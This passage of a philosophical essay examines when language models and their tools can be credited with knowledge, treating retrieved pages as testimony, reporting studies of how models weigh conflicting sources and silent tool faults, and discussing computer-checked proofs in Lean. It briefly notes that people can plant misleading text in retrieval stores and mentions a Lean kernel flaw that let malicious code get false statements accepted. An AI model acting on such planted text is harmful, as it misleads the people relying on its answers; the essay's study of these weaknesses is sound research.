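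A language model can't fully match Temp2, because its weights are fixed while her brain keeps learning. If a website gives two wrong closing times during a conversation, the model may start treating it as unreliable, but only until the conversation ends, unless the software saves a note. The model may also have learned in training to treat certain kinds of page as unreliable, but that won't change if those pages improve. So a model might monitor its sources well for an hour, but it would need some form of memory to do so over several months.

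### The slaves of Calvisius Sabinus

Wheeler discusses credit using a story from the Roman philosopher Seneca. Calvisius Sabinus was very rich and had such a bad memory that he sometimes forgot the names of Ulysses and Achilles. He bought expensive slaves and had them trained to memorize poetry. At dinner parties he kept them at the end of his couch and asked them for verses to repeat, but he often failed to repeat them. He believed he knew whatever any of his slaves knew.

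Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that owning a cognitive resource brings credit for using it correctly, but wrong to think of ownership as property. The ownership that counts is *functional integration*, meaning that the resource works as part of the person's own cognitive system. Wheeler takes this approach from Rupert, who uses it to argue that the mind stays inside the body because only lasting parts are integrated in the right way. Wheeler replies that a system can include some parts briefly. He doesn't specify how much integration is enough, which is the hardest part of the question.

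The company that runs assistants for two hundred museums is much like Sabinus. It may own the model, the software and the store, but owning them doesn't mean it knows any museum's closing time. A model also doesn't know what is in a database just because developers have connected the two. Sabinus couldn't reliably repeat a verse he had just heard, which suggests that he and his slaves were poorly integrated. A model that has the current page in its context and still wrongly answers 5 pm has a similar problem.

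### Dividing the credit for 8 pm

At least four contributors helped produce the museum assistant's answer. The page's author is the main reason the answer is 8 pm rather than some other time, as the passer-by was for Morris. (Whether the model may simply trust that author is a question about testimony.) The search engine found the page and ranked it above older copies. The model understood the question and read the right line. The developers trained the model and, like Joseph, found a way around a known weakness, giving the model a search tool partly because they knew its weights would go out of date.

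The model's share of the credit depends on what it did. Suppose the software searched with the visitor's exact words and the model copied the time from the first result. Reading the page correctly took some ability, but the model would have copied 5 pm from an old page just as readily, so its ability does little to explain why the answer is true. This model contributed even less than Morris, who would at least have noticed an absurd reply.

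Now suppose the model wrote the query itself and added the city's name because another museum has the same name. The model would then have helped bring up the right page. Lackey allows that people can earn credit by choosing a source well, as when someone researches doctors' credentials before deciding whom to consult. The model earns credit for a good query in the same way, but less of it, because it chose the search terms and not the page.

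If the first result was a 2019 page that listed 5 pm, and the model noticed the date, rejected the page and searched again, then the model has the best claim to credit. A less careful model with the same tools would have given a false answer. By the kind of comparison Vaesen used against crediting Sissi, the answer is true because of this model.

Such comparisons are still a poor measure of ability. Suppose a search engine's first result is wrong for 30 out of 100 questions, and a careful model finds the right answer to 20 of those. It gets 90 right, against 70 for a model that copies the first result. With a better search engine, the first result is wrong for only 3 questions, and the careful model corrects 2 of them, getting 99 right against 97. It corrects two-thirds of the errors in both cases, but its contribution falls from 20 answers to 2. If credit depended on how much difference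 a model made, improving its search engine would make it less of a knower. A better test is whether the model would have caught errors if there had been any, which is close to what Palermos requires.

The result can also depend on whether we are asking about the model's knowledge or the deployed system's. If a date filter in the software removed the 2019 page before the model saw it, the credit for that goes to the system, which includes the filter, rather than to the model. The system might then meet the ability condition even if the model alone doesn't.

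### Behaviour that would show integration

A tester could look for integration without knowing anything about a model's inner workings. The simplest test is to put a faulty page at the top of the search results, such as one with an old date, one for a museum in another city or one that gives a closing time of 3 am. An integrated model should search again, use a better page or tell the visitor that the hours are uncertain. The tester also has to include good pages, because a model that rejects every page isn't monitoring anything. A model that relied on 90 of 100 good pages would be telling good from faulty fairly well if it relied on only 20 of 100 faulty pages, but hardly at all if it relied on 85.

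Conflicts between sources would test Pritchard's second sign. For example, a curator might say during the conversation that the museum is closing early this Thursday, while the museum's page still lists closing time as 8 pm. The tester would check whether the model considers both in its answer and looks for a recent notice. To test for information flowing both ways, the tester could check whether a detail on one page, such as a mention of separate holiday hours, changes the model's next search.

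Clark's Wednesday example suggests a longer test. A tester could give a model two websites, one of which lists wrong hours only for public holidays, and provide the correct hours a few turns later. A model that monitors its sources should come to rely less on that site for holidays while still using it for ordinary days. The tester could then switch which site is unreliable and see whether the model adjusts. Repeating the test in new conversations, with and without a memory file, would show whether the sensitivity lasts and whether it depends on the file.

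Evaluators should also run each test with the software's filters turned off, or the model might get credit for what the filters do. A page with the right date and a false but plausible closing time would not be a fair test of integration, because even a careful human reader would probably believe it. Lackey says that Morris knows where the tower is, even though he would also have believed a confident liar.

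## Retrieved documents as other people's testimony

Comparing a document store to Otto's notebook treats retrieved text as a kind of memory. But Otto wrote his own entries, while someone on the museum's staff wrote the page that gives 8 pm. A model reading that page seems more like Morris at the station, who learned where the tower was from a passer-by. Philosophers call what someone else says or writes *testimony*, and they disagree about when it gives the hearer knowledge. If retrieved text is testimony, the model can learn from the page without the page being part of its mind, but it has to be entitled to trust whoever wrote the page.

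### Remembering and hearing from others

The argument for treating retrieved text as testimony has four steps:

1. Someone who remembers a fact keeps a belief they already had, along with their reasons for it.
2. Someone who learns a fact from a speaker or writer forms a new belief, and their reason for it is that this person said so.
3. Before it reads the page, the model has no belief that the museum closes at 8 pm. Afterwards it has the author's word, but not the author's reasons.
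4. So the model learns the closing time from testimony and doesn't remember it.

The philosopher Tyler Burge would reject the contrast between the first two steps. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that Burge considers both processes *purely preservative*, meaning they pass on a belief without adding to or changing its justification. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on her memory of the earlier lines, but her reasons for the conclusion are her premises, not facts about her memory. Burge thinks that if a colleague tells her a theorem and all goes well, she takes over the colleague's justification in much the same way. His telling her explains how she got the belief, but it isn't one of her reasons for holding it.

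Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, reply with an example in which Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben then gets evidence that he only hallucinated Mary's remark, he loses his justification. Someone who used a diagram to understand the Pythagorean theorem would still be justified in believing it after learning that the diagram was a hallucination. So Ben's justification depends partly on Mary having made the remark. The same seems true of the museum's assistant. If the model were shown that a software fault had put an invented page into its context, it would no longer have a reason to answer 8 pm, although it would understand the claim as well as before.

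Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, defends the contrast between memory and testimony using the example of a detective who concludes from clues that Professor Plum is the murderer. When the detective later reports this to the chief of police, his reasons are still the clues, even if he isn't thinking of them. The chief doesn't know the clues, so he needs his own reasons to trust the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and finds the name in an old diary. Barnett argues that he is now in the chief's position, although he wrote the entry himself.

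Barnett supports this by comparing two informants. Sherlock has good reasons for what he tells you and Clouseau doesn't, but you have no evidence that favours either of them. It would be irrational to believe one and not the other, so your two beliefs are equally justified. Memory is different, because your earlier reasons are still available to you. Suppose you formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. If you have forgotten nothing by Wednesday, you can see that your reasons for the second belief are bad and that you should give it up. Barnett allows that you would ordinarily get knowledge only from Sherlock. Similarly, an assistant that reads two equally official-looking pages, one accurate and one neglected, may be equally justified in accepting both but get knowledge only from the accurate one.

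None of this refutes Clark and Chalmers. Barnett doubts that Otto's diary works like memory, but concedes that if it is part of Otto's mind, his reasons for his beliefs extend into it too. Otto would then believe the address because a trusted source gave it to him, not because he read it in the diary. This concession could support counting an agent's own notes as memory. It gives much less support for counting the museum's page, because the model never had any reasons for 8 pm that the page could have kept.

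Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, challenges the comparison with memory by asking whether human memory itself meets the Clark–Chalmers conditions. He thinks it meets only one of them, constant presence. People store things they never accepted, can't retrieve much of what they have stored, and often judge a memory's likely origin before they accept it. Remembering also involves rebuilding. For example, people who study a list containing "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas" regularly remember "sleep", which wasn't on it. Michaelian concludes that a notebook isn't a form of memory, because it exists to keep exact copies, whereas human memory exists to construct useful representations, including ones of possible futures.

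Michaelian points out that this conclusion is compatible with the extended mind, because a notebook could do some other cognitive job. The conclusion also doesn't make the notebook testimony. Michaelian separates what memory is for from whether it can preserve justification, so step 1 can still hold even if memory rebuilds its contents. Matthen (2010), in *Is Memory Preservation?*, also disputes Burge's picture of memory as a conduit, but agrees that people may reason from what they remember without first establishing that their memory is reliable. The main dispute about testimony is whether readers may treat a stranger's page the same way.

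### What a reader needs before trusting a writer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that hearers need positive reasons to think that testimony is reliable, and that those reasons can't themselves rest ultimately on testimony. Global reductionists ask for evidence that people generally tell the truth. This is hard to get without circularity, because checking Alice's word may require relying on Bill's, and checking Bill's may require relying on Carly's. Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Critics object that a three-year-old has no such reasons and still learns from her parents.

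For the museum's assistant, the local version sounds like good practice. The address belongs to the museum, the date is recent, and museums rarely lie about their hours. But a model that learned only from text learned even that last fact from other people's writing, so on a strict reading it could never be justified in believing any page. Some models can test a few claims directly, for example by running code, but this is little help with opening hours. It seems better to relax the requirement than to accept that conclusion, since few adults have personally checked much of what they rely on when they judge a source.

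*Non-reductionists* hold that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have reason for doubt. Some add that hearers must stay alert for such reasons. On this view, a model could accept the museum's page by default but would have to respond to an old date or a conflicting notice. Critics usually object that non-reductionism licenses gullibility. In an example from Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report and none to believe it. Perrine argues in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* that this counterexample fails. Even so, a passage that software pastes into the context with no author, date or address is uncomfortably similar to the notebook.

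Malmgren gives children and adults different standards. A small child may believe something just because someone said it. An adult knows that speakers can be insincere or mistaken, and has to infer that the best explanation of the statement is that it is true. Language models have read many stories about people who lie or get things wrong, so the adult standard applies to them, even though they have confirmed very little for themselves. *Conspiracies and Lyes*, a thesis on testimony, stresses that testimony differs from both memory and perception because a speaker can have good reason to lie. Retrieval systems face this risk because people can plant text to mislead the models that read it.

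Lackey also separates a statement's reliability from its speaker's beliefs. She describes a creationist teacher who tells her class that humans descended from earlier hominids, as her job requires. The teacher doesn't believe it, but Lackey thinks the pupils can still know it. By this standard, the employee who typed the museum's page can think the museum closes at 6 pm, as long as she copied 8 pm from the official schedule. The page would need to come from a process that reliably produces true statements. This is the easiest standard to test, because evaluators can count how often pages of a given kind are right.

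One of the hybrid views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes requires that the speaker actually be reliable and that the hearer have enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational. This is probably the most workable standard for retrieval, because developers can control much of what goes into a store and the model can check each passage for signs that it is unreliable.

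### Sorting stores by author

A stranger's web page is the clearest case of testimony. The reader has to consider both whether the author was honest and whether the author was in a position to know, since one doesn't guarantee the other. A rival attraction may know the museum's hours and have a motive to misstate them, while a blogger may honestly report hours that are three years out of date.

The business that runs an assistant, called its operator, often supplies a policy file, and much of what the file contains isn't testimony. If the operator is a museum, the file might include "Don't discuss ticket resale", which is an order and so can't be true or false. "Visitors may re-enter until 6 pm" is a statement, but an unusual one, because the museum makes the rule and can hardly be mistaken about it, though the file may be out of date. "Ours is the finest collection in the region" is ordinary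 testimony from an interested party, and the museum's role as operator doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The disputed case is a note the agent wrote last week. In Barnett's version of the story, Otto writes down both the museum's address and the person who gave it to him. If the notebook is part of his mind, he still has that person's word as his reason even after he forgets being told. If it isn't, his only reason is that the address is in his notebook. The difference matters when a source turns out to be unreliable. An assistant that learns this about a listings site should drop every note it took from there, which it can do only if the notes name the site. If a note reads only "closes 8 pm Thursday," the agent has only its own earlier word to rely on, much like the detective with his lost diary.

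A note by another copy of the model comes from a system with the same weights but a different conversation. For Barnett's purposes, it doesn't matter whether the two copies count as the same author, because a reader needs reasons to trust the note either way. Shared errors are a bigger concern. If two people each misread 10% of pages, independently, both misread the same page only 1% of the time. Two copies of one model may misread the same 10% of pages, so the second copy's agreement adds little evidence. Relatedly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's characteristic mistakes are especially likely to spread when an outside source repeats them.

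Text from another AI system raises the question of whether there is a speaker. Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, bases the right to trust speakers on a connection between assertion, reason and truth, which he thinks the output of a clock lacks. It is hard to say whether a generated summary has that connection. Anyone who thinks that testimony must express a belief has to decide whether the system has beliefs before counting its summary as testimony. Lackey's approach avoids this question because it allows a summary to be a reliable statement even if it expresses no belief, as the teacher's lesson was.

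### The objection that training text is testimony too

People wrote nearly all the text that models learn from, so the weights might seem to hold testimony just as the document store does. The model presumably learned the museum's old closing time, 5 pm, from a page much like the one that now lists 8 pm. If testimony can't be memory, the model may have no memory of facts at all.

But people also learn most facts from others. Inga may have read the address of the Museum of Modern Art in a newspaper, and we still say she remembers it. Whether she remembers it depends on how she holds the information now. To explain how memory differs from a notebook, Michaelian quotes John Sutton, who draws on neural-network models of memory. Entries in a notebook stay separate and have no effect until someone reads them, whereas items in Inga's memory can blend, interfere with one another and continually affect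 how she processes other things. This account of memory also describes a language model's weights well. The old 5 pm closing time, for example, shaped the plan for a visitor's evening although nobody had asked about closing times.

The weights are therefore a better candidate for memory than the store is, though an imperfect one. A model often can't tell which text taught it a fact, so it resembles a person who has forgotten where they learned something. Barnett treats such cases as hard and bases the contrast on easier ones, where people still have their reasons. The model also could not reject a text during training, since the developers chose the data and the training procedure adjusted the weights to fit it. But the model can see a retrieved page's address and date before it answers, when it can still choose whether to accept the page. Theories of testimony offer guidance on that choice.

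### How models weigh sources that disagree

Early experiments concentrated on the content of documents. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined how relevance and style affect which evidence models find convincing, but not whose evidence it is. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the author. They took fictional people, buildings and products, and made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as someone's date of birth. Each of 13 open-weight models had to choose between the two values, first with no sources and then with an invented source attached to each table. The experimenters measured how much the sources changed the model's probabilities:

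preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives table A a 50% chance when no sources are given, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The facts were fictional, so nothing in the weights could favour either answer.

Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This looks like a crude version of what local reductionists ask for, since the models gave more weight to the kinds of source that are usually more careful.

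Repetition easily overturned this order. When two social media users each had a copy of the same table, every model favored their version over the government agency's, and the preference moved by about 34 points on average. It moved by 30 when both copies came from a single user, even though repeating a claim adds no evidence. But when the experimenters listed two users above one copy of the table, it moved by only 6, and the models still favored the agency. Two independent witnesses are better than one, but the models were mostly responding to repeated text. A museum's document store with nine old copies of a page and one current copy could cause the same mistake without anyone intending it.

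Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training worked better, reducing the repetition effect in one small model by up to 79% while preserving at least 72% of its original preferences. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and newer systems now outperform all of them, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants.

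Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested stronger models on a subtler problem. Their six models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and then gave an estimate of its own. In one scenario an analyst reports a customer retention rate with an impossibly narrow margin of error. For a rate p measured on n customers, the 95% margin is about

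1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a rate of 75% and 2,400 customers, this comes to 1.7 percentage points either way, a range about 3.5 points wide. The analyst's range is 0.06 points wide.

When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. They did much worse on a similar flaw in marketing data, which takes more specialised knowledge to see. To measure reliance on the analyst in the group conversation, Pradhan and Goley used (ŷ − c)/(a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others' figures. The score is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. Across the three scenarios, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 when the analyst's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. GPT-5.4 distinguished the two cases a little better, averaging 0.48 when the statistics were impossible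 and 0.58 when they were valid.

Some models noticed the problem but still relied heavily on the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow range suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated 52 to 55% when the analyst had said 49% and the others about 82%, which is a score of between 0.8 and 0.9. Even a non-reductionist would say that this model was no longer entitled to trust the analyst, because it had found a reason for doubt. However, when the analyst described a method that made no sense for the subject, most models gave the claim hardly more weight than a bare assertion, so they weren't simply impressed by technical language.

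Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for. They conclude that it produced general scepticism rather than better judgement, but their figures for two models are more encouraging. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while its reliance on valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.50. GPT-5.4's reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 on impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 on valid ones. Qwen 32B relied more on both kinds when given the checklist. In practice, such a checklist would not be available, because nobody can list the flaws in a document before finding them.

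These results matter for justification because, on a principle Barnett defends, reasons justify a belief only if the person holds the belief for those reasons. A model's ability to spot a bad statistic therefore doesn't help justify its belief if the model doesn't use that ability. Similarly, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that systems about equally good at recognising the more reliable source differed widely in how much the sources' track records affected their final choice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* adds that a model can check a suggested answer and explicitly reject it, yet the suggestion can still control the answer the model gives.

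Giving a model a way to settle the disagreement may work better than asking it to judge the sources. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, the stronger systems returned to nearly perfect accuracy when they received a trusted check of the disputed fact. The museum's assistant could get such a check by opening the live page, if the museum keeps that page up to date.

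## Knowledge from calculators, code and proof checkers

Someone at the museum typed its closing time, 8 pm, into its web page. When a visitor asks at 5:40 pm how many minutes are left and the assistant's calculator returns 140, no person has stated that answer. The model has to rely on the calculator itself, and philosophers disagree about how much this differs from relying on a speaker.

In "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" (2006), Ernest Sosa argued that learning from testimony is one way of learning from an instrument. On this view, it hardly matters whether anybody asserted the instrument's output. According to Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), he reasoned that instruments and speakers both have a stable disposition to indicate the truth, and that people get knowledge from either one if that disposition is reliable. Someone who uses a GPS device usually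 has little idea how it works and doesn't first infer that it is accurate.

Other philosophers think it does matter, because a speaker can vouch for a particular claim. Freiman and Miller credit this objection to Sanford Goldberg and illustrate it with a man called Sam. If Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she is responsible for that claim. If his thermometer shows that his daughter's temperature is 38.2°C, its makers have at most promised that it is generally accurate, and only Sam is responsible for believing this reading.

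Freiman and Miller reply that people sometimes act as instruments too. In their example, a constable asks how his wife is, and a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour pass the question along and shout back that she's fine. These go-betweens vouch only for passing the message on accurately. But the wife vouches for the answer, and nobody vouches for the calculator's 140. So a calculator's output isn't testimony in the ordinary sense, even if Sosa is right that knowledge from calculators and knowledge from testimony both depend on reliability.

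An instrument's reliability also depends on people. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and scientists had to adjust them until they agreed. Freiman and Miller use this history to argue against Sosa, because they think he treats reliability as simply a fact about the finished device. A calculator tool similarly needs developers to test and repair it, and the model using it can rarely check whether they have.

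Designers can also make a machine mislead. A call centre may tell callers that they are third in line because that number keeps them waiting, and carmakers set speedometers to read slightly high. Freiman and Miller call machine output *quasi-testimony* if its designers made it resemble testimony and it follows similar norms. An automated flight announcement is an example. Since a calculator's result and a stranger's web page both reach a language model as text, the model may need a label from the software to distinguish them.

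### Three links between a question and a computed answer

Many assistants have a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes. Suppose the museum's director uploads two days of visitor figures and asks what share of visitors came after 5 pm.

| Day | Visitors | After 5 pm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Thursday | 900 | 450 | 50% |

The model writes a program that averages the two days' shares of visitors who came after 5 pm, and the interpreter correctly returns (10% + 50%)/2 = 30%. That is the average daily share, but the question was about the share of all visitors. Of the 1,000 visitors, 460 came after 5 pm, so the right answer is 46%.

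Three things have to go right before the director gets a correct answer by a sound route:

1. The model puts the right question to the tool.
2. The tool works.
3. The model reads the output correctly.

The program that returned 30% failed at the first link. If it had specified the right calculation but the tool had silently dropped Thursday's row, the result would have been 10%. If the program had printed the share who came *before* 5 pm and the model had misread it, the model would have told the director 54%. The second link can also fail even when the tool works correctly. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, attributes such failures to the whole chain from agent to tool, including the software that connects them.

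Improving the tool may therefore do little good. Suppose that the model gives the tool the right input 95% of the time, the tool works 99.9% of the time and the model interprets the output correctly 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three steps succeed in about 93.0% of cases (0.95 × 0.999 × 0.98). A perfect tool would raise this only to 93.1%. With the original tool, raising the rate of correct inputs to 99% would bring it to 96.9%.

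A broken link can still lead to a true answer. If 500 people had visited on each day, with the same daily shares, 300 of the 1,000 visitors would have come after 5 pm, and the bad program's 30% would have been right. The model's answer would then have been true by luck, like Henry's belief, which was true because he happened to look at the only real barn.

Checking the final answer won't reveal this kind of luck, so some engineers check how the model reached it. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test on systems that extract figures from technical datasheets. The experimenters withheld either the tools for finding the right part of a document or the tools for cross-checking it, and then set the final value to an acceptable one. A detector that looked for missing tool use caught all 32 such runs completed by GPT-5.1 and all 21 completed by Qwen3.6-27B. This is a weak test, because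 the detector's rules covered exactly the tools the experimenters had taken away. The detector would miss a model that used all its tools on the wrong document.

### Whether models notice a faulty tool

A tool fault is *silent* if the tool returns a wrong value in the usual format without an error message. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, counts out-of-date values as silent faults. In an early study, *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues gave language models a deliberately broken calculator, and the models often accepted its wrong results. The models caught more errors when the prompt included a short warning.

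Training has since made agents much better at handling faults that produce an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reviews several studies of this. One method, PALADIN, trains agents on examples of failed tool calls, and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Silent faults are still harder, since a plausible number gives an agent no reason to try something else. ToolMaze, a test in which agents can switch to other tools, found that recovery fell most when the fault was silent, because agents accepted the corrupted output. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reports a similar result from its own experiments.

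Ordinary software can check each tool result before the model uses it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested such a detector on faults copied from real incidents. The detector flagged about 46% of them with one model and 45% with another. It caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values (a closing hour of 27 would break one), but only 6 of the 27 in which the wrong text looked plausible, as "6 pm" would on the museum's page.

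Agents completed about two-thirds of the tasks despite the faults, with or without the detector. But completing a task doesn't show that an agent noticed a fault. Wrong values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the experimenters could trace them, and about two-thirds of the runs where they spread still passed. So in about 13% of the traceable runs, an agent passed while carrying a false value forward.

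The same detector flagged only about 425 (0.80%) of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. Some of these were probably false alarms, and the detector must have missed many errors that looked plausible, so the true fault rate could be higher or lower. If most tools are this dependable, a model that trusts them all will usually be right. On Sosa's view, it could learn from a good calculator even if it would never notice a bad one. Palermos's stricter account of integration requires that the model, or the system it belongs to, would respond if something went wrong.

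### The dispute over computer proof

Philosophers argued about relying on computers long before language models used them. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a long list of cases and had a computer check them, because no person could have checked them all by hand.

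In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem has changed what "proof" means. Mathematicians had expected a person to be able to survey a proof from beginning to end. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his conclusion that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", or from experience, because the computer or the program might have gone wrong. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept any result that a genius named Simon says he has verified. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same logical form as "Simon says", although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

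Tyler Burge disagreed in a 1998 article, "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds". He extended his account of testimony to cover computer-aided proof, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes. He relied on his distinction between justification and entitlement, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains. People have a *justification* for a belief when they can cite reasons for it, but they can also have an *entitlement* to a belief without being able to cite any. Burge thought that a mathematician can be entitled to accept a computer's result without first collecting evidence about the machine. She has to look at the screen, but she also has to look at a proof on paper, and few people conclude that a paper proof gives only empirical knowledge.

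The disagreement is about whether the computer's reliability is one of her reasons or only a condition that must hold. If she learned that the machine was faulty, she would lose her right to believe the result. This seems to favour Tymoczko, and it resembles Christensen and Kornblith's case of the hallucinated remark. Burge could answer that she would also have to give up a paper proof if she learned that she had been feverish when she checked it. That is a good answer to the claim that computers made mathematics empirical for the first time, but it is weaker support for the view that the knowledge is a priori in either case. On both views, someone who suspects an error should read the program, run it on another machine or write a second one.

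Paul Humphreys described the difficulty without appealing to the a priori. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that affect whether its result is right. Some computations are opaque to everyone because they have more steps than anyone could examine. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 451 days just to read it, without checking it.

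### What it means for Lean to accept a proof

A proof checker deals with this opacity by moving most of the trust to one program. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the checker most mathematicians prefer. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a core program called the *kernel* checks every step. If the kernel works properly and the proof contains no placeholders or added axioms, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses.

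This guarantee doesn't depend on who found the proof. If a model fails 99 times and succeeds once, the failures don't count against the proof that Lean accepted. The same three links still have to hold, though, and the kernel secures only the middle one, which can itself break. The July 2026 release notes for Lean (2026) describe a fix for a flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, an online forum post by skybrian, quotes the developers' account of how an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture had relied on the flaw. The developers released the fix one hour after receiving a report of the flaw.

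Asking the right question, in Lean's case, means writing a formal statement that matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. A theorem about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 5 is true whatever it claims, because there are no such numbers. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a reader who missed the contradiction might think the theorem established something.

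An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original quickly, but some statements are very long. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. An error in defining one of the groups would probably leave the list incomplete, so the statement would be false and could not be proved. However, the proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

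A proof that Lean accepts may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with the Lean version and finds that the two arguments do not correspond. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but readers can't infer from the Lean proof that the written argument is sound. The paper also proves that no program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. This rules out a perfect general translator, but experts can still check the translation of a particular theorem.

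### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Withdrawals and repairs together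 come to about 2% of the manuscripts, but only four days had passed, so this figure is weak evidence of how many errors the rest contain.

The Lean code also covers less than a reader might assume. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main result in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Anyone who took this file as a check of the whole conjecture would misread the output, much as the museum's model did when it reported 54%.

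In December, OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere without its standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also contain an argument that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the theorem Lean accepted doesn't cover that claim.

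According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the October release nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena wrote that many of the papers still hadn't been systematically tested, though there was no reason to expect them to fail. The model produced the proofs faster than people could check the statements against the originals.

### Who knows a theorem that nobody has followed

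Suppose a model finds a proof, Lean accepts it and no person has followed the argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes such results but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", which is close to Tymoczko's complaint about Simon. Friedman thinks mathematicians should apply a standard of doubt under which they don't know a result until they have studied it and convinced themselves. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that the profession as a whole accepts a theorem only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their work, and that posting 722 manuscripts does none of this.

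Friedman's standard is a sensible rule for research but seems too strict as a condition on knowledge. Lean's mathematical library contains nearly 300,000 theorems, which its users can cite without proving them again. If people knew only the theorems whose proofs they had followed, most mathematicians would not know much of the mathematics they use.

People who rely on these tools often lack understanding. Friedman borrows an example from the writer David Bessis, who suggests trying to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points. Anyone who tries soon sees why it can't be done, and a certificate from Lean would not give them that insight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI made a similar point about the October release, which they called "the beginning, not the completion".

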